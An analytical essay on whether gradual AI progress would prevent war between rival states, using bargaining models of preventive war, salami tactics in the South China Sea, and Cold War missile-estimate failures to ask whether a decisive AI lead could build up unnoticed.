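A state that can never find the right month to attack may also have no good reason to attack. In political scientists' bargaining models of war, whether a declining state gains by fighting depends heavily on how fast it is declining. If power shifts slowly enough, both sides can prefer peace in every year, even if the declining state ends up with almost nothing.

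### Why rivals usually prefer a bargain

War destroys things that both sides want, so two governments that agreed on its likely outcome would both gain by settling on similar terms without fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), by James Fearon, examines why states sometimes fight anyway. Suppose two states dispute something worth 10 units. Each has a 50 per cent chance of winning it in a war, and each would lose 2 units from the fighting itself. War is then worth an average of 3 units to each state, so both would prefer any division that gives each more than 3.

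Fearon discussed three reasons why states might fight anyway. They may have private information about their strength or resolve, and an incentive to bluff about it. They may want something that can't be divided, though he thought states could usually compromise by linking several issues or making side payments. Or they may face a commitment problem, in which a rising state can't credibly promise not to use its future strength against its rival, so the rival may prefer to fight now.

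Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argued that disputes over indivisible prizes are commitment problems too. Two states could always hold a lottery for such a prize, with the same odds as a war and none of the destruction, but they don't because the loser could refuse to hand the prize over.

Decline alone therefore doesn't explain why a state starts a preventive war. The rising state would rather wait until it is stronger, and it could offer its rival concessions to let it wait. An explanation of the war has to show why the rising state can't offer enough.

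### How fast is too fast?

A simple model gives a limit on how fast power can shift without giving the declining state a reason for war. Suppose the disputed stake yields 1 unit a year for ever, and both states discount the future at a rate r of 10 per cent a year. Owning the whole stake is then worth 1/r, or 10 units, today. If the declining state fought, it would win the whole stake with probability p, now 50 per cent, and war would reduce its payoff by C, or 2 units. Its chance of winning falls by s each year. Each year the rising state offers it a share of that year's yield, and never offers more than it has to.

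Fighting today is worth p/r − C, or 3 units, to the declining state. To keep the peace, the rising state has to give it a yearly return on those 3 units, which is p − rC, or 0.3 at 10 per cent. The rising state also has to make up for the decline, because a year's delay reduces the value of fighting by s/r. If the declining state's chances fall by 3 points a year, that is another 0.3. The declining state therefore needs 0.6 units in the first year, or 60 per cent of the yield.

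The rising state can't give away more than the whole yield. Peace therefore holds only as long as p − rC + s/r is no more than 1, which is the same as

s ≤ r(1 − p + rC).

With these numbers, the limit is 0.07, or 7 points a year. A fall of 3 points a year for ten years stays within it. If the same 30-point fall came in one year, the rising state would have to give the declining state more than three times one year's yield to keep the peace. The declining state would get at most one year's yield by waiting and would then have almost no bargaining power, so it would attack.

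Neither path to war needs a triggering event. Suppose the declining state's chance of winning falls by 2 percentage points a year at first, and the speed of the decline doubles every year. The state accepts the payments for almost two years and then attacks, when its chance of winning has fallen to about 42 per cent. The only change that day is that the speed of the decline passes the limit. In this model, a government with perfect information always knows when to attack, but an outsider might have no idea why it chose that day.

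Peace doesn't protect the declining state's position either. On the slow path, its share of the yield falls from 60 per cent in the first year to 30 per cent at the end of the tenth. By then it would have only a one-in-five chance of winning a war, so fighting is worth nothing to it and the rising state stops paying. The declining state accepts this because, at the start, ten years of payments are worth 3 units, the same as a war.

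That bargain looks reasonable only to a government that cares fairly little about the distant future. A more patient government tolerates much less decline:

| Discount rate | Fastest peaceful decline | Shortest peaceful time for a 30-point fall at constant speed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 7 points a year | 4.3 years |
| 5 per cent | 3 points a year | 10 years |
| 2 per cent | 1.1 points a year | 28 years |

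A government that discounts the future at 2 per cent would go to war over a decline of 3 points a year, which a less patient government would accept. Whether a shift is slow enough to avoid war therefore depends on how much a government values the future. Leaders who think in generations have more reason to fight over a gradual shift than leaders who think about the next election.

The limit also assumes that the rising state sets the terms. Suppose instead that the declining state makes the offers, and that its rival would also lose 2 units by fighting. Even after a 30-point fall in one year, the declining state could keep 4 units, because the rival would accept any offer that matched the 6 it could expect from war. Waiting would then be worth about 4.6 units today, compared with 3 from attacking, so the sudden shift would stay peaceful too. Real bargaining lies somewhere between these two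 cases. But a state with a decisive advantage could, by definition, dictate terms, so assuming that the rising state sets them better fits the fear of such an advantage.

### What war would destroy

Powell shows more generally that bargaining fails if the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than everything the two sides would save by not fighting. He finds the same mechanism in models of coups, civil wars and preventive war. In his model of preventive war, the declining state makes the offers and war destroys a fraction d of the stake. If both states are very patient, a sudden shift causes war only if it exceeds d/(1 − d).

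| Share of the stake that war destroys | Sudden shift needed to cause war |
|---|---|
| 10 per cent | more than 11 points |
| 20 per cent | more than 25 points |
| 50 per cent | more than 100 points, which is impossible |

A war that would destroy half of what the two sides are fighting over is never worth starting, however fast the balance of power shifts. This supports Fearon's optimism about nuclear powers, since a nuclear war would presumably destroy far more than half. It also means that whether progress is gradual matters less, because nuclear powers would have little reason to fight over a sudden leap either.

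The same arithmetic is much less reassuring about attacks that destroy little. If an act of sabotage would destroy only 1 per cent of the stake, a shift in power of slightly more than 1 point is enough to give a reason for it. The condition fits sabotage only loosely, because sabotage delays a rival and seldom settles who wins. But Root (2026) reaches a similar result in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. In his simplest game, which has one round, the United States and China each choose sabotage, even though both economies would grow fastest if they cooperated. This happens even without "wonder weapons" or preemptive strikes, which make the situation less stable when he adds them. Gradual progress may therefore prevent open war but do little to prevent covert attacks.

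### Losing everything without a war

In the examples so far, power shifts by itself, but it may also shift because of what one side concedes. Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, modelled two states that repeatedly divide territory, where the territory a state holds today determines its chance of winning a war tomorrow. In each round one state announces a new division, and the other accepts it or fights. Each concession by the weaker state makes the next demand harder to resist. Even so, Fearon found that it never fights, provided that small changes in territory cause only small changes in the odds of winning and that the states can divide the territory as finely as they like. The stronger state always demands the most that its rival would give up rather than fight.

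Suppose each state's chance of winning is in proportion to the square of the territory it holds, so that a state with 55 per cent of the land would win about 60 per cent of wars. If next year's gains count for 90 per cent of this year's and war again costs 2 units, Fearon's equations give this path:

| Year | Stronger state's share of the land | Its chance of winning a war |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55 per cent | 60 per cent |
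| 5 | 63 per cent | 74 per cent |
| 10 | 76 per cent | 91 per cent |
| 12 | 87 per cent | 98 per cent |
| 14 | 100 per cent | – |

The stronger state takes less than 1.5 points in the first year and no more than about 3 in any of the first nine years. By the time the yearly losses get large, the weaker state has almost no chance of winning a war, and in the end it prefers to cease to exist without fighting.

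Fearon calls this behaviour salami tactics and shows that it doesn't always end so badly. If extra territory improves the odds only a little, the concessions stop at a rough balance of power from almost any starting point. For AI, the equivalent question is how much a lead helps a state get further ahead. If better AI mostly helps build even better AI, the laggard is in the position of the weaker state above. If the laggard can copy most of what the leader does, the gap may settle at a level that both can accept. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth, and the answer could change as AI takes over more of the research.

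Fearon's peaceful result breaks down if something makes a state's odds of winning jump. A state that gains the far bank of a river may suddenly be much more likely to win, so its rival may prefer to fight before it crosses. The result can also break down if the states can only trade in large pieces, because a state may fight to avoid giving up even the smallest one. Powell accepts that jumps and large pieces are dangerous but thinks Fearon exaggerates the danger. In Fearon's model, any jump at all can cause war between very patient states, because the losses from war become negligible next to everything they expect in the future. If war instead destroys a fixed fraction d of the stake, Powell finds that only a jump larger than d/(1 − d) is sure to cause fighting, and he doubts that many rivers and mountains shift the odds that much.

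### When the rival's progress is hidden

All these results assume that both sides can see how the balance is changing. As Kreps points out, AI has no visible indicators comparable to missile counts.

Return to the state whose chance of winning is 50 per cent and falling by 3 points a year. Suppose it can't rule out that its rival will instead make a 30-point leap in the coming year. A rival that really is advancing slowly then has to pay for the suspicion that it isn't:

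| Suspected chance of a leap this year | Share of this year's yield that keeps the peace |
|---|---|
| 0 | 59 per cent |
| 5 per cent | 71 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 84 per cent |
| 16 per cent | 100 per cent |

If the declining state thinks its rival is likely enough to be secretly about to leap ahead, it attacks, possibly without cause. The rival can't reassure it with generous offers, because a state that was about to leap ahead would make the same ones. Gradual progress keeps the peace here only if the declining state believes it is gradual. A state that suspects nothing won't attack, but its rival may then build up a lead unnoticed.

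Better information would help the honest rival. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an online essay that applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence, favours more transparency for that reason, although it concedes that a country might learn something that makes it more worried. Powell gives a historical example. Through the 1930s, Britain and France made larger and larger concessions to Hitler without knowing how much he wanted. After he occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, the British government grew more confident that it faced an opponent it was unwilling to satisfy. A few days before the war began, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that if Hitler really wanted land in the East, he saw no way to accommodate him. Uncertainty had delayed the war, and Britain fought once it knew more.

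### Does a decisive advantage need a leap?

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, apply similar reasoning to artificial superintelligence (ASI). The usual argument for an American race to ASI assumes that ASI would give its first developer a decisive military advantage. They argue that this would require military capability to improve extremely fast, or even discontinuously. If it improved gradually, other states could start their own projects and keep up, leaving the first developer without a decisive advantage over them.

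They think it unlikely that a leader would slowly pull away, for two reasons. Gradual gains would spread across borders, and a state can stay competitive without being at the technological frontier. The losing states would also see the result coming and could use espionage or military force long before it arrived.

Of these reasons, only the spread of AI supports the view that gradual progress defuses conflict, because a laggard that gets the technology too has little reason to attack. If the laggard has to use force to stop the leader from pulling away, the reason for war remains and gradual progress only gives the laggard more time to start one. Even then, it may never attack, because it would have to choose a day and could keep postponing it. Katzke and Futerman themselves warn that an American project may provoke an attack if spies can't steal its secrets.

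History gives some reason to expect slow shifts in power. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, call large and rapid shifts in economic power "exceedingly rare". If AI affects the balance of power mainly through economic growth, as businesses learn to use it, the shift may be as slow as earlier ones. But people worry about superintelligence because it might be an exception, and past cases can't show whether it would be.

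Formal models of the AI race often can't settle the question either, because they assume a sudden advance. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) define AGI as a technology that is a "discontinuous change" from existing AI, and assume that exactly one country develops it. They find that countries tend to speed up if the benefits of being first exceed the perceived risks. This finding is hard to apply when two countries' AI improves every month and neither is ever clearly first.

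### Gradual but too fast

Gradual progress can still shift power faster than the limit. Delaney expects a continuous transition to superintelligence to take months to years. If the balance of power shifted by 30 points over two years, it would move by little more than a point a month, and no month would stand out. But that is 15 points a year, about twice the limit for a government that discounts the future at 10 per cent, and a more patient government would have a lower limit. Steady progress on AI benchmarks doesn't rule this out, because nobody knows how much military power a given improvement adds.

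A state that keeps pace with the leader may also remain at a disadvantage. Suppose a laggard stays exactly one year behind, and the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months. The laggard's AI will always be limited to tasks an eighth as long as those the leader's AI can complete. If that difference matters little in war, the two states are close to parity, but if it matters a lot, the laggard is permanently weaker even though it never falls further behind. It may then prefer to fight before the gap begins to affect military strength.

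The gain may also come all at once, for the same reason that AI's results at Slay the Spire jumped. Suppose a state has to destroy 200 enemy missiles before any can be launched, and each attack on a missile succeeds or fails independently. If its success rate per missile rises from 98 per cent to 99.9 per cent, its chance of destroying all of them rises from 2 per cent to 82 per cent. Smooth progress in finding and hitting missiles could therefore suddenly change what the attacker can do, much like the river in Fearon's model. Real attacks wouldn't be independent, and the attacker couldn't be sure of its own figures, which is Fearon's main reason for doubting that anyone would try. But the rival may not want to rely on those doubts for its safety.

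The leader could share the wealth that superintelligence produced, so a lump like this isn't indivisible in the ordinary sense. The essay on superintelligence argues that such an offer would be very attractive compared with the risk of nuclear war, if the others could trust it. Its author thinks that a country that developed superintelligence alone would more likely than not gain a decisive advantage, and nobody could then hold it to its promises. The author suggests making promises believable with reliable lie detection, or with an AI that would refuse to help its own country subjugate others. Neither exists yet, and the laggard would also have to be convinced that the method worked.

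### Reasons that don't depend on speed

Even a very slow shift in power leaves some reasons for war in place. Powell shows that an advantage in striking first works like a sudden shift in power, because a state that chooses to negotiate gives its rival the chance to strike first. Suppose each side would win 60 per cent of the wars it started and 40 per cent of the wars its rival started. A state that lets its rival strike first then lowers its chance of winning by 20 percentage points at once, however slowly the balance of power is shifting. In this example, patient states would fight if war destroyed less than a sixth of what they were fighting over. If AI gives a large advantage to whoever launches the first cyberattack, gradual progress won't remove this danger and may create it.

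Leaders also have interests of their own. In another of Powell's models, the faction in power decides whether the country fights, and a victory improves its chances of staying in office. The faction may choose war even when a settlement would be better for the country as a whole, because its domestic rivals can't credibly promise to look after it once they take over. A government that expects to lose office for having let another country get ahead in AI might reason the same way, even if that country's lead grew slowly.

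A state may attack because deterrence has become too expensive, even if the balance of power isn't shifting. Suppose it keeps half of the stake, worth 5 units, but must spend 0.3 units a year for ever on the forces that protect it. If that spending has a present value of 3 units, peace is worth only 2. A war that removed the threat would be worth 3, so the state would attack. For AI, the expense might be the cost of matching a rival's data centres year after year.

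Powell cites a 1953 letter from President Eisenhower to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, about the cost of deterring the Soviet Union. Eisenhower feared that if the United States had to bear this cost indefinitely, the result would be war or some form of dictatorship. In that case, he wrote, the government would have to consider whether it had a duty to start the war at "the most propitious moment that we could designate", though the United States never chose such a moment.

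## How far do states get by small steps?

In Fearon's model, a weaker state can lose all its land in small pieces, none of them worth fighting a war over. Governments do deliberately use small steps against their rivals, and they have gained a good deal this way, though some have misjudged how much the other side would tolerate.

### How the tactic works

*Salami Tactics* (2021) traces the term to at least the late 1940s, when the Hungarian Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi claimed to have cut away his domestic rivals like slices of salami. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence*, Schelling credits the idea to children. A child who is told not to go in the water will sit on the bank with his feet in it. If nobody objects, he stands up, since no more of him is wet than before, and then he starts to wade. Soon his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight.

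States can gain on each other by small steps because most commitments are vague at the edges. No government starts a war the first time a few drunken soldiers stray across its border, so a rival can test the border with something equally minor. If it meets resistance, it says the trespass was an accident; otherwise it carries on, and the trespass becomes a precedent. Where no sharp line separates a minor offence from a major one, Schelling writes, the rival can enlarge the intrusion "by imperceptible degrees".

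A fait accompli is a gain taken quickly and without consent, which leaves the other side to accept it or escalate. It can be a single large act. An article in War on the Rocks gives the example of Egypt's President Nasser, who nationalised the Suez Canal in 1956 in a move that was neither gradual nor coercive. *Salami Tactics* defines its subject as the repeated use of limited faits accomplis against a rival, each too small to provoke major retaliation. Schelling's version can be smoother, like a patrol that goes slightly further every week. Even a small fait accompli happens on a particular day, so a state looking for a trigger has something to respond to, whereas a steady increase may have no such day.

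Once the step is complete, the defender can undo it only by starting a confrontation itself. In the formal model in *Salami Tactics*, the defender should accept the step if the harm from retaliating would outweigh the present and future influence it expects to save. Its decision therefore depends heavily on how many further steps it expects.

Take a rival that wants ten pieces of territory, each worth 3 units to the defender. Retaliating costs the defender 10 units, recovers the piece the rival has just taken and ends the series, but doesn't recover pieces that the defender let go earlier. If the defender thinks each step is as likely as not to lead to another, it expects to lose about 6 units by accepting the first, so it accepts. To prefer retaliation, it would have to be much surer that more was coming:

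| Piece just taken | Loss from now on if the rival takes everything | Chance of each further step needed to justify retaliation |
|---|---|---|
| First | 30 | 71 per cent |
| Fourth | 21 | 73 per cent |
| Sixth | 15 | 80 per cent |
| Seventh | 12 | 88 per cent |
| Eighth | 9 | retaliation never pays |

The defender learns more about its rival with every step, but it also has less left to protect. By the eighth piece, it would be right to give in even if it knew the rival would take everything. It would then have lost 30 units to avoid losing 10.

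The example assumes that the defender accepts its past losses. Real leaders may keep judging their losses from the old position for some time, so a rival has good reason to build on anything it seizes before they make up their minds.

Accepting a step also makes the defender's next threat less believable. Schelling thought this happened to the United States over the Berlin Wall. It had never clearly promised to prevent the wall, but some people expected it to act, and when it did nothing it had to argue afterwards that it had lost nothing rightfully its own. He also cited the Volciani, a people in ancient Spain, who turned down an alliance with Rome because Rome had failed to defend its ally Saguntum against Hannibal.

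### What states have gained

In *By fait accompli, not coercion*, Altman (2017) counted 112 cases between 1918 and 2016 in which a state seized land from another by fait accompli. Over the same period, only thirteen publicly declared threats led a state to hand over territory.

These figures are counts, not success rates. States may attempt faits accomplis much more often than they make threats, and a threat that worked in private would not appear among the thirteen. A count of seizures also doesn't show how often a state that took one piece later tried to take another.

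States also choose their targets carefully. Altman's *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (2020) finds that states attempting conquest used to start a war and then try to occupy large territories, but now more often seize a small area and try to avoid a war. They increasingly pick places with few inhabitants and no garrison. The seizures that passed without a war are therefore weak evidence of what would happen if a state took something its rival cared about more. Even careful states misjudge their targets, and Altman's book *Taking Territory* (2026), which covers 175 attempts at conquest between 1918 and 2024, concludes that miscalculated faits accomplis set off many of the wars since 1945.

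### China in the South China Sea

In 1995 China occupied Mischief Reef, which lies inside the Philippines' exclusive economic zone, the waters where a coastal state has the right to fish and drill. It put up a few huts on stilts and said they were shelters for fishermen. The Philippines protested strongly, but the huts stayed.

In 2012 Chinese and Philippine ships faced each other for weeks at Scarborough Shoal, an uninhabited atoll that both countries claim. The Philippine ships withdrew to end the standoff, and China has controlled the shoal ever since. The Philippines took its case to international arbitration and largely won. The 2016 ruling invalidated China's claims to virtually the whole South China Sea, but China, which had refused to take part, dismissed it.

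By then China was already enlarging the reefs it held. According to AP's *The Philippines protests China's floating 'structure' on the disputed South China Sea* (2026), it turned seven of them into missile-protected island bases, three with runways fit for military aircraft. Mischief Reef is now one of these bases.

The United States has repeatedly said that it must defend the Philippines if anyone attacks Filipino forces, ships or aircraft. China gained a chain of military bases by putting up huts, outlasting another country's ships and piling sand on reefs, which are hard to describe as armed attacks. The places were uninhabited, and none of these steps gave Washington a clear occasion to fight.

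China is still taking small steps at Scarborough Shoal, which it declared a nature reserve in 2025. The Maritime Executive's *Philippines Raise Alarm Over New Chinese Structures at Scarborough Shoal* (2026) reports that the Philippines counted eight buoys, antennas and other structures there between October 2025 and June 2026. The largest was a floating platform that China calls a research facility. Sato (2026), in *Occupational Risk?*, used ships' tracking signals to measure the Chinese coast guard's presence in ship-days (one ship present for one day). The total was 516 in 2024, 1,099 in 2025 and 933 in the first half of 2026. The daily average therefore rose from between one and two ships in 2024 to about three in 2025 and five in early 2026, though no single extra ship would have justified a confrontation.

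### What has stopped small steps

Small steps can fail if the defender starts to treat the whole series as one act. Schelling thinks the Soviet Union used salami tactics in Cuba for a long time before it discovered, in October 1962, that the United States would tolerate only so much. After Moscow put nuclear missiles on the island, President Kennedy demanded their removal and announced a naval blockade that would stay until they were gone.

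Schelling points out that Kennedy addressed the Soviet Union directly and expressed concern for the Cubans. This made the missiles a dispute between the superpowers, so Kennedy's reputation depended on the outcome. The Soviet reply the next day accused the Americans of piracy and treated the matter as an affront to Cuba, which made it easier for Moscow to back down. The blockade also left Moscow to choose whether to escalate. Schelling observes elsewhere in the chapter that cutting off supplies does little on the first day and not much more on the second, so no particular day calls for a violent response. Kennedy had answered small steps with a measure that also worked slowly. Firmness was only part of the reason the crisis ended, because he also promised not to invade Cuba and privately agreed to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

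A defender can sometimes avoid using force. In 1945 French troops occupied the Aosta Valley in northern Italy, which France hoped to annex, and announced that they would treat any attempt to remove them as a hostile act. President Truman told General de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until the troops left. France depended completely on those supplies, and it withdrew the troops.

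Another method is to make the next step impossible without an obvious attack. In slides for the research company NSI (2018), Altman recommends tripwires, small forces that a rival would have to attack in order to advance, and gives West Berlin as the precedent. He also warns that deploying a tripwire can itself be a provocation, and that clearly declaring what one will defend is not a complete solution. Schelling adds that a government can discourage probing by overreacting now and then, since its rival can no longer be sure which steps are safe.

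The Philippines is now trying to treat China's steps as a series. When the platform appeared at Scarborough, a coast guard spokesman compared it with the fishermen's shelters of 1995, and the head of the armed forces vowed not to let a small structure grow into an island again. Robles (2026), in *'Not a single inch'*, reports that observers suspect China of using scientific work, as it has before, to expand its military presence. The Philippines also takes small steps. Geo News' *China moves to block access to disputed South China Sea Shoal* (2026) describes a 352-metre floating barrier that China stretched across the entrance in April 2026 and that seems to have been gone within days. The Philippines had cut similar barriers before. But the number of Chinese ships has kept rising, because recognising the pattern does not spare a defender the harm of a confrontation.

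### Is AI progress a salami tactic?

*Salami Tactics* lists five conditions that make the method attractive, and AI progress seems to meet all of them. Retaliation would be dangerous, since the leading countries have nuclear weapons. A rival would find the gains hard to reverse, because it can destroy a data centre but can't make researchers forget what they have learned. The steps cost the government little if customers and investors pay for them. The government can also calm its rival's fears by pointing out that companies are only trying to sell software. Finally, every advance makes further ones possible.

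But AI progress doesn't fit the definition of a fait accompli, which is a deliberate change to the status quo to a rival's disadvantage. A company that releases a better model usually wants to beat other companies, and it doesn't take territory or cross a border. In that respect, AI progress is more like Iran's uranium enrichment, which also took place within its own borders, than the occupation of a reef.

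A state that wanted to respond to a rival's AI progress would have a weaker case than the Philippines had. The Philippines could cite the law of the sea, a favourable ruling and an alliance with the United States, but it still didn't get its reefs back. No treaty limits how capable a country's AI may become, so a state that bombed a data centre to stop a product launch would look like the aggressor, and its allies would have an excuse to stay out.

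The state would also learn less about its rival's intentions. Suppose a government thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its neighbour is hostile. It believes a hostile neighbour would take another step nine times out of ten when it had the chance, and a harmless one only three times out of ten. Each step would then triple the government's odds that the neighbour is hostile, and four steps would raise its estimate from 10 per cent to 90. It would learn almost nothing from the release of better AI models, because companies would release them whatever their government was planning. After four new models, its estimate would still be about 10 per cent.

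China's story about the fishermen was a pretext, as the runway eventually showed. The commercial explanation for AI is mostly true, so later events may never disprove it, even if a government uses the same models to dominate its rivals.

A declining state may not need proof of hostility, though, because the commitment problem exists even with a friendly rival. With AI, everyone expects another step, but its military value is uncertain. The defender in the table above knew what each piece was worth and had to guess whether the rival would take another. A government facing AI progress might accept ten new models because each looks worth 1 unit, when the tenth is actually worth 50.

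Governments can still use salami tactics with AI. The deliberately slow build-up that Delaney imagines would be one example, though an outsider would struggle to tell it from ordinary business. The laggard can also use them, by stealing a few files from a rival's laboratory, then a whole model, then tampering with a training run. Those steps do cross a border, so the leader would have the better claim to be the victim.

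## Could a decisive AI advantage build up unnoticed?

A government could accept each of a rival's new AI models without noticing that together they had given the rival a decisive advantage. People often miss gradual change in much simpler things, and intelligence services have misjudged slow build-ups even of weapons they could photograph.

### Why people miss gradual change

*Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999, chapter "Perception"), a collection of articles written for CIA analysts, describes a series of drawings that change almost imperceptibly from a man into a woman. People who see only a certain drawing from the middle of the series are equally likely to see a man or a woman. People who have looked through the series from the man's end keep seeing a man long after someone new to the series would see a woman, and those who start from the other end make the opposite mistake.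 Heuer concludes that people fit new information into the picture they already have, and that this is why they often miss gradual change.

Vague early information makes this worse. The psychologists Jerome Bruner and Mary Potter showed people blurred pictures of everyday things, such as a fire hydrant, and slowly brought them into focus. The blurrier the picture was at the start, and the longer people had looked at it, the sharper it had to become before they recognised it. Heuer's explanation is that people guess early, grow attached to the guess, and need much more evidence to abandon it than they needed to make it. If the result carries over to intelligence work, an analyst who has followed a problem since the evidence was vague may be at a disadvantage compared with a minister who first hears of it when the evidence is clear.

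The way analysts work can add to the problem. After the Arab-Israeli War of 1973, which surprised Washington, American intelligence agencies reviewed their performance. According to *Perception*, they found that analysts had often hurriedly compared each day's reports with the previous day's, without studying the accumulated evidence as a whole.

Suppose something rises by 1 unit a month, but each monthly measurement is typically off by 5 units. The difference between two measurements is then typically off by about 7, so an analyst who compares each month with the last will see almost nothing but noise. From the same data, an analyst who compares each month with the first will see a change twice the typical error after about 14 months, and one who fits a line through all the measurements will need only 11 of them.

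Anyone who follows the news can see that AI models are getting better, so their progress isn't hidden in noise like this. The drawings are a closer parallel, because someone who keeps seeing a man notices every line on the page but puts the lines together into the wrong figure. Similarly, a government that decided years ago that AI was a commercial technology could follow each new model closely and still think of it as a product.

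The experiments support this only loosely. Volunteers looked at pictures briefly and alone, while governments employ many people who argue with each other, some of whom will have started with the opposite expectation. But Heuer doubted that analysts could protect themselves by keeping an open mind, and he quoted the political scientist Richard Betts, who reluctantly saw some truth in the saying that open minds are empty. Heuer instead advised agencies to re-examine important problems from the ground up at intervals. A government that did so might notice a gradual change suddenly, when a review reached the cabinet or a new minister asked a basic question.

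### How Washington misjudged Soviet missiles

In December 1957, two months after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, American analysts expected it to have up to 500 intercontinental missiles by mid-1961. According to Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, it had four. The analysts had little information and leaned towards the worst case because they thought an underestimate could bring disaster, while an overestimate would only waste money. Satellite photographs largely settled the matter in 1961. By September, analysts had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, according to the US State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961).

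Better photographs didn't help nearly as much with the medium-range missiles that the Soviet Union was aiming at Europe and Asia. The analysts could see many of the launchers, but they kept underestimating how many more would follow:

| Date of estimate | Launchers expected when the build-up ended |
|---|---|
| February and December 1960 | 250 |
| June 1961 | 275–300 |
| September 1961 | 350–450 |
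| July 1962 | 550–650 |
| March 1963 | 700–750 |
| Actual peak | 709 |

Each time, the analysts raised their figure to fit the new evidence and again expected the build-up to level off. Garthoff thinks they mainly misjudged what Moscow wanted. Americans cared most about weapons that could cross an ocean and considered shorter-range ones peripheral, but Soviet leaders had American and allied nuclear forces near their borders. In 1963 the analysts admitted "difficulty understanding the Soviet rationale" for building so many.

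They needed about three years to get the number right. A capability that doubles every four months grows about 500-fold in that time, so if an intelligence service took as long to correct its view of AI, that view could be badly out of date.

US intelligence analysts also underestimated the growth of the Soviet intercontinental missile force. In March 1963 they saw no evidence that Moscow was trying to match the United States in numbers of these weapons (US State Department, *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63*, 1963). The Soviet force stayed at 209 launchers until 1965, which seemed to prove them right, but then grew about sevenfold by 1971. According to the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development, 1960-72*, the analysts hadn't recognised how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or exceed the American force. They underestimated the number of launchers by about as much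 as they had overestimated it in the previous decade.

The strategist Albert Wohlstetter (1974) thought the earlier overestimate had led Americans to believe that their government regularly overestimated Soviet forces, even while it was underestimating them. He examined 51 predictions about Soviet weapons that two secretaries of defence had given to Congress, all covering deployments that nobody could yet see. His articles started a long public dispute. The Arms Control Association's *The Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate in Foreign Policy* describes his broader claim that the Soviet Union was rushing ahead while the United States was moving backward.

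Some analysts then made the opposite mistake and overestimated the Soviet buildup. According to *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), the Soviet Union caught up with the United States in the mid-1970s, when each had roughly 2,200 warheads on land-based intercontinental missiles, and was adding about 500 a year. At that rate it would have had about 7,000 by the mid-1980s, but some intelligence projections for that time were as high as 14,000.

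This history shows that a well-funded intelligence service can misjudge a slow build-up for years, even when it can count the weapons. The Soviet Union overcame a large disadvantage while American analysts underestimated it, but the United States could still have retaliated against any attack, so the history doesn't show that a rival can gain a decisive advantage this way. American analysts also overestimated Soviet strength in the late 1950s, when they were most frightened. Officials may therefore be more likely to miss a rival's AI progress if they think of it as peripheral, as they did the medium-range missiles, than if they already fear it.

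### How a small lead could become large

Delaney describes how a country whose AI systems had begun to improve themselves could turn a small lead into a large one. It could use its better AI to build up its economy, then its industry and finally its armed forces, and to interfere with its rival's AI projects, all without a sudden leap.

A laggard that never falls further behind in time may still see the gap widen. Suppose that two countries follow exactly the same path, with the laggard one year behind, and that AI makes economic growth double every year. These rates are far beyond anything in history and serve only to show the mechanism:

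| Year | Leader's growth | Laggard's growth | Leader's economy compared with laggard's at the end of the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 per cent | 2.5 per cent | 1.05 times as large |
| 2 | 10 per cent | 5 per cent | 1.1 times |
| 3 | 20 per cent | 10 per cent | 1.2 times |
| 4 | 40 per cent | 20 per cent | 1.4 times |
| 5 | 80 per cent | 40 per cent | 1.8 times |
| 6 | 160 per cent | 80 per cent | 2.6 times |

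The laggard's government could well be pleased with these results. Its economy grows faster every year, and its engineers still reproduce every foreign advance within twelve months. But the leader's economy goes from 5 per cent larger than the laggard's to more than twice its size. The argument depends on accelerating growth, because if growth were fast but steady, the same one-year delay would leave the ratio between the two economies unchanged.

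Many researchers doubt that it will. Rendall and colleagues cite two who think that AI could bring a century's worth of technological progress in a decade, but also sceptics who point out that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production. Those delays would slow the leader down and make its gains easier to see. New factories and power stations show up in satellite photographs, and a government could hardly miss 80 per cent growth in its rival's economy. By the fifth year in the table, everyone would know about the leader's advantage. The danger is that the laggard doesn't understand in the second or third year where the gap is leading, and that by the fifth the leader is strong enough to defend itself against any attack.

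### What a rival can see

Outsiders can learn a good deal about a country's AI by photographing its data centres, estimating how many advanced chips they hold, testing the models its companies release and reading what its researchers publish. But the essay in AI Frontiers argues that computing power, chips and data centres are poor measures of progress, because new algorithms, new model designs and more efficient ways of learning from data can matter just as much, and none of these shows up in aerial or satellite photographs.

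The essay's main example is DeepSeek-R1, which a Chinese company released in January 2025 after spending much less than American companies did on comparable systems. The essay cites a report that senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations professed surprise. A spy agency that only counted chips would probably have ranked DeepSeek too low. But DeepSeek announced the model itself, so the surprise ended the day it was released. The case shows that outsiders can misjudge how efficiently a rival uses its chips, but not that a rival could hide a large lead for long.

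A laboratory could hide a lead by delaying the release of its best models. If it waits six months to release each one and capability doubles every four months, its secret model is about 2.8 times as capable as its public one. If AI research speeds up and capability doubles every two months, the same delay hides an eightfold difference. Outsiders who judge the laboratory by its released models would therefore underestimate it more as its lead became more important to them, unless they had spies inside.

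According to the AI Frontiers essay, security at the leading American laboratories is lax and China can spy more easily than the United States for now, although at least a dozen American laboratories build advanced models. Leading Chinese companies increasingly publish their models, which helps American analysts, but their laboratories are harder to infiltrate. A government could also spread false information to make its AI look worse than it is. But companies that need customers and investors have a reason to make their AI look better, and after years of promotional claims a foreign analyst may discount a true one.

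Better security makes it harder for rivals to notice each other's progress, because measures that keep spies from stealing a model also keep them from finding out what it can do. Anyone who wants rivals to be able to see dangerous progress has to accept some theft, and Delaney notes that supporters of deterrence by sabotage might oppose the strictest level of security for that reason.

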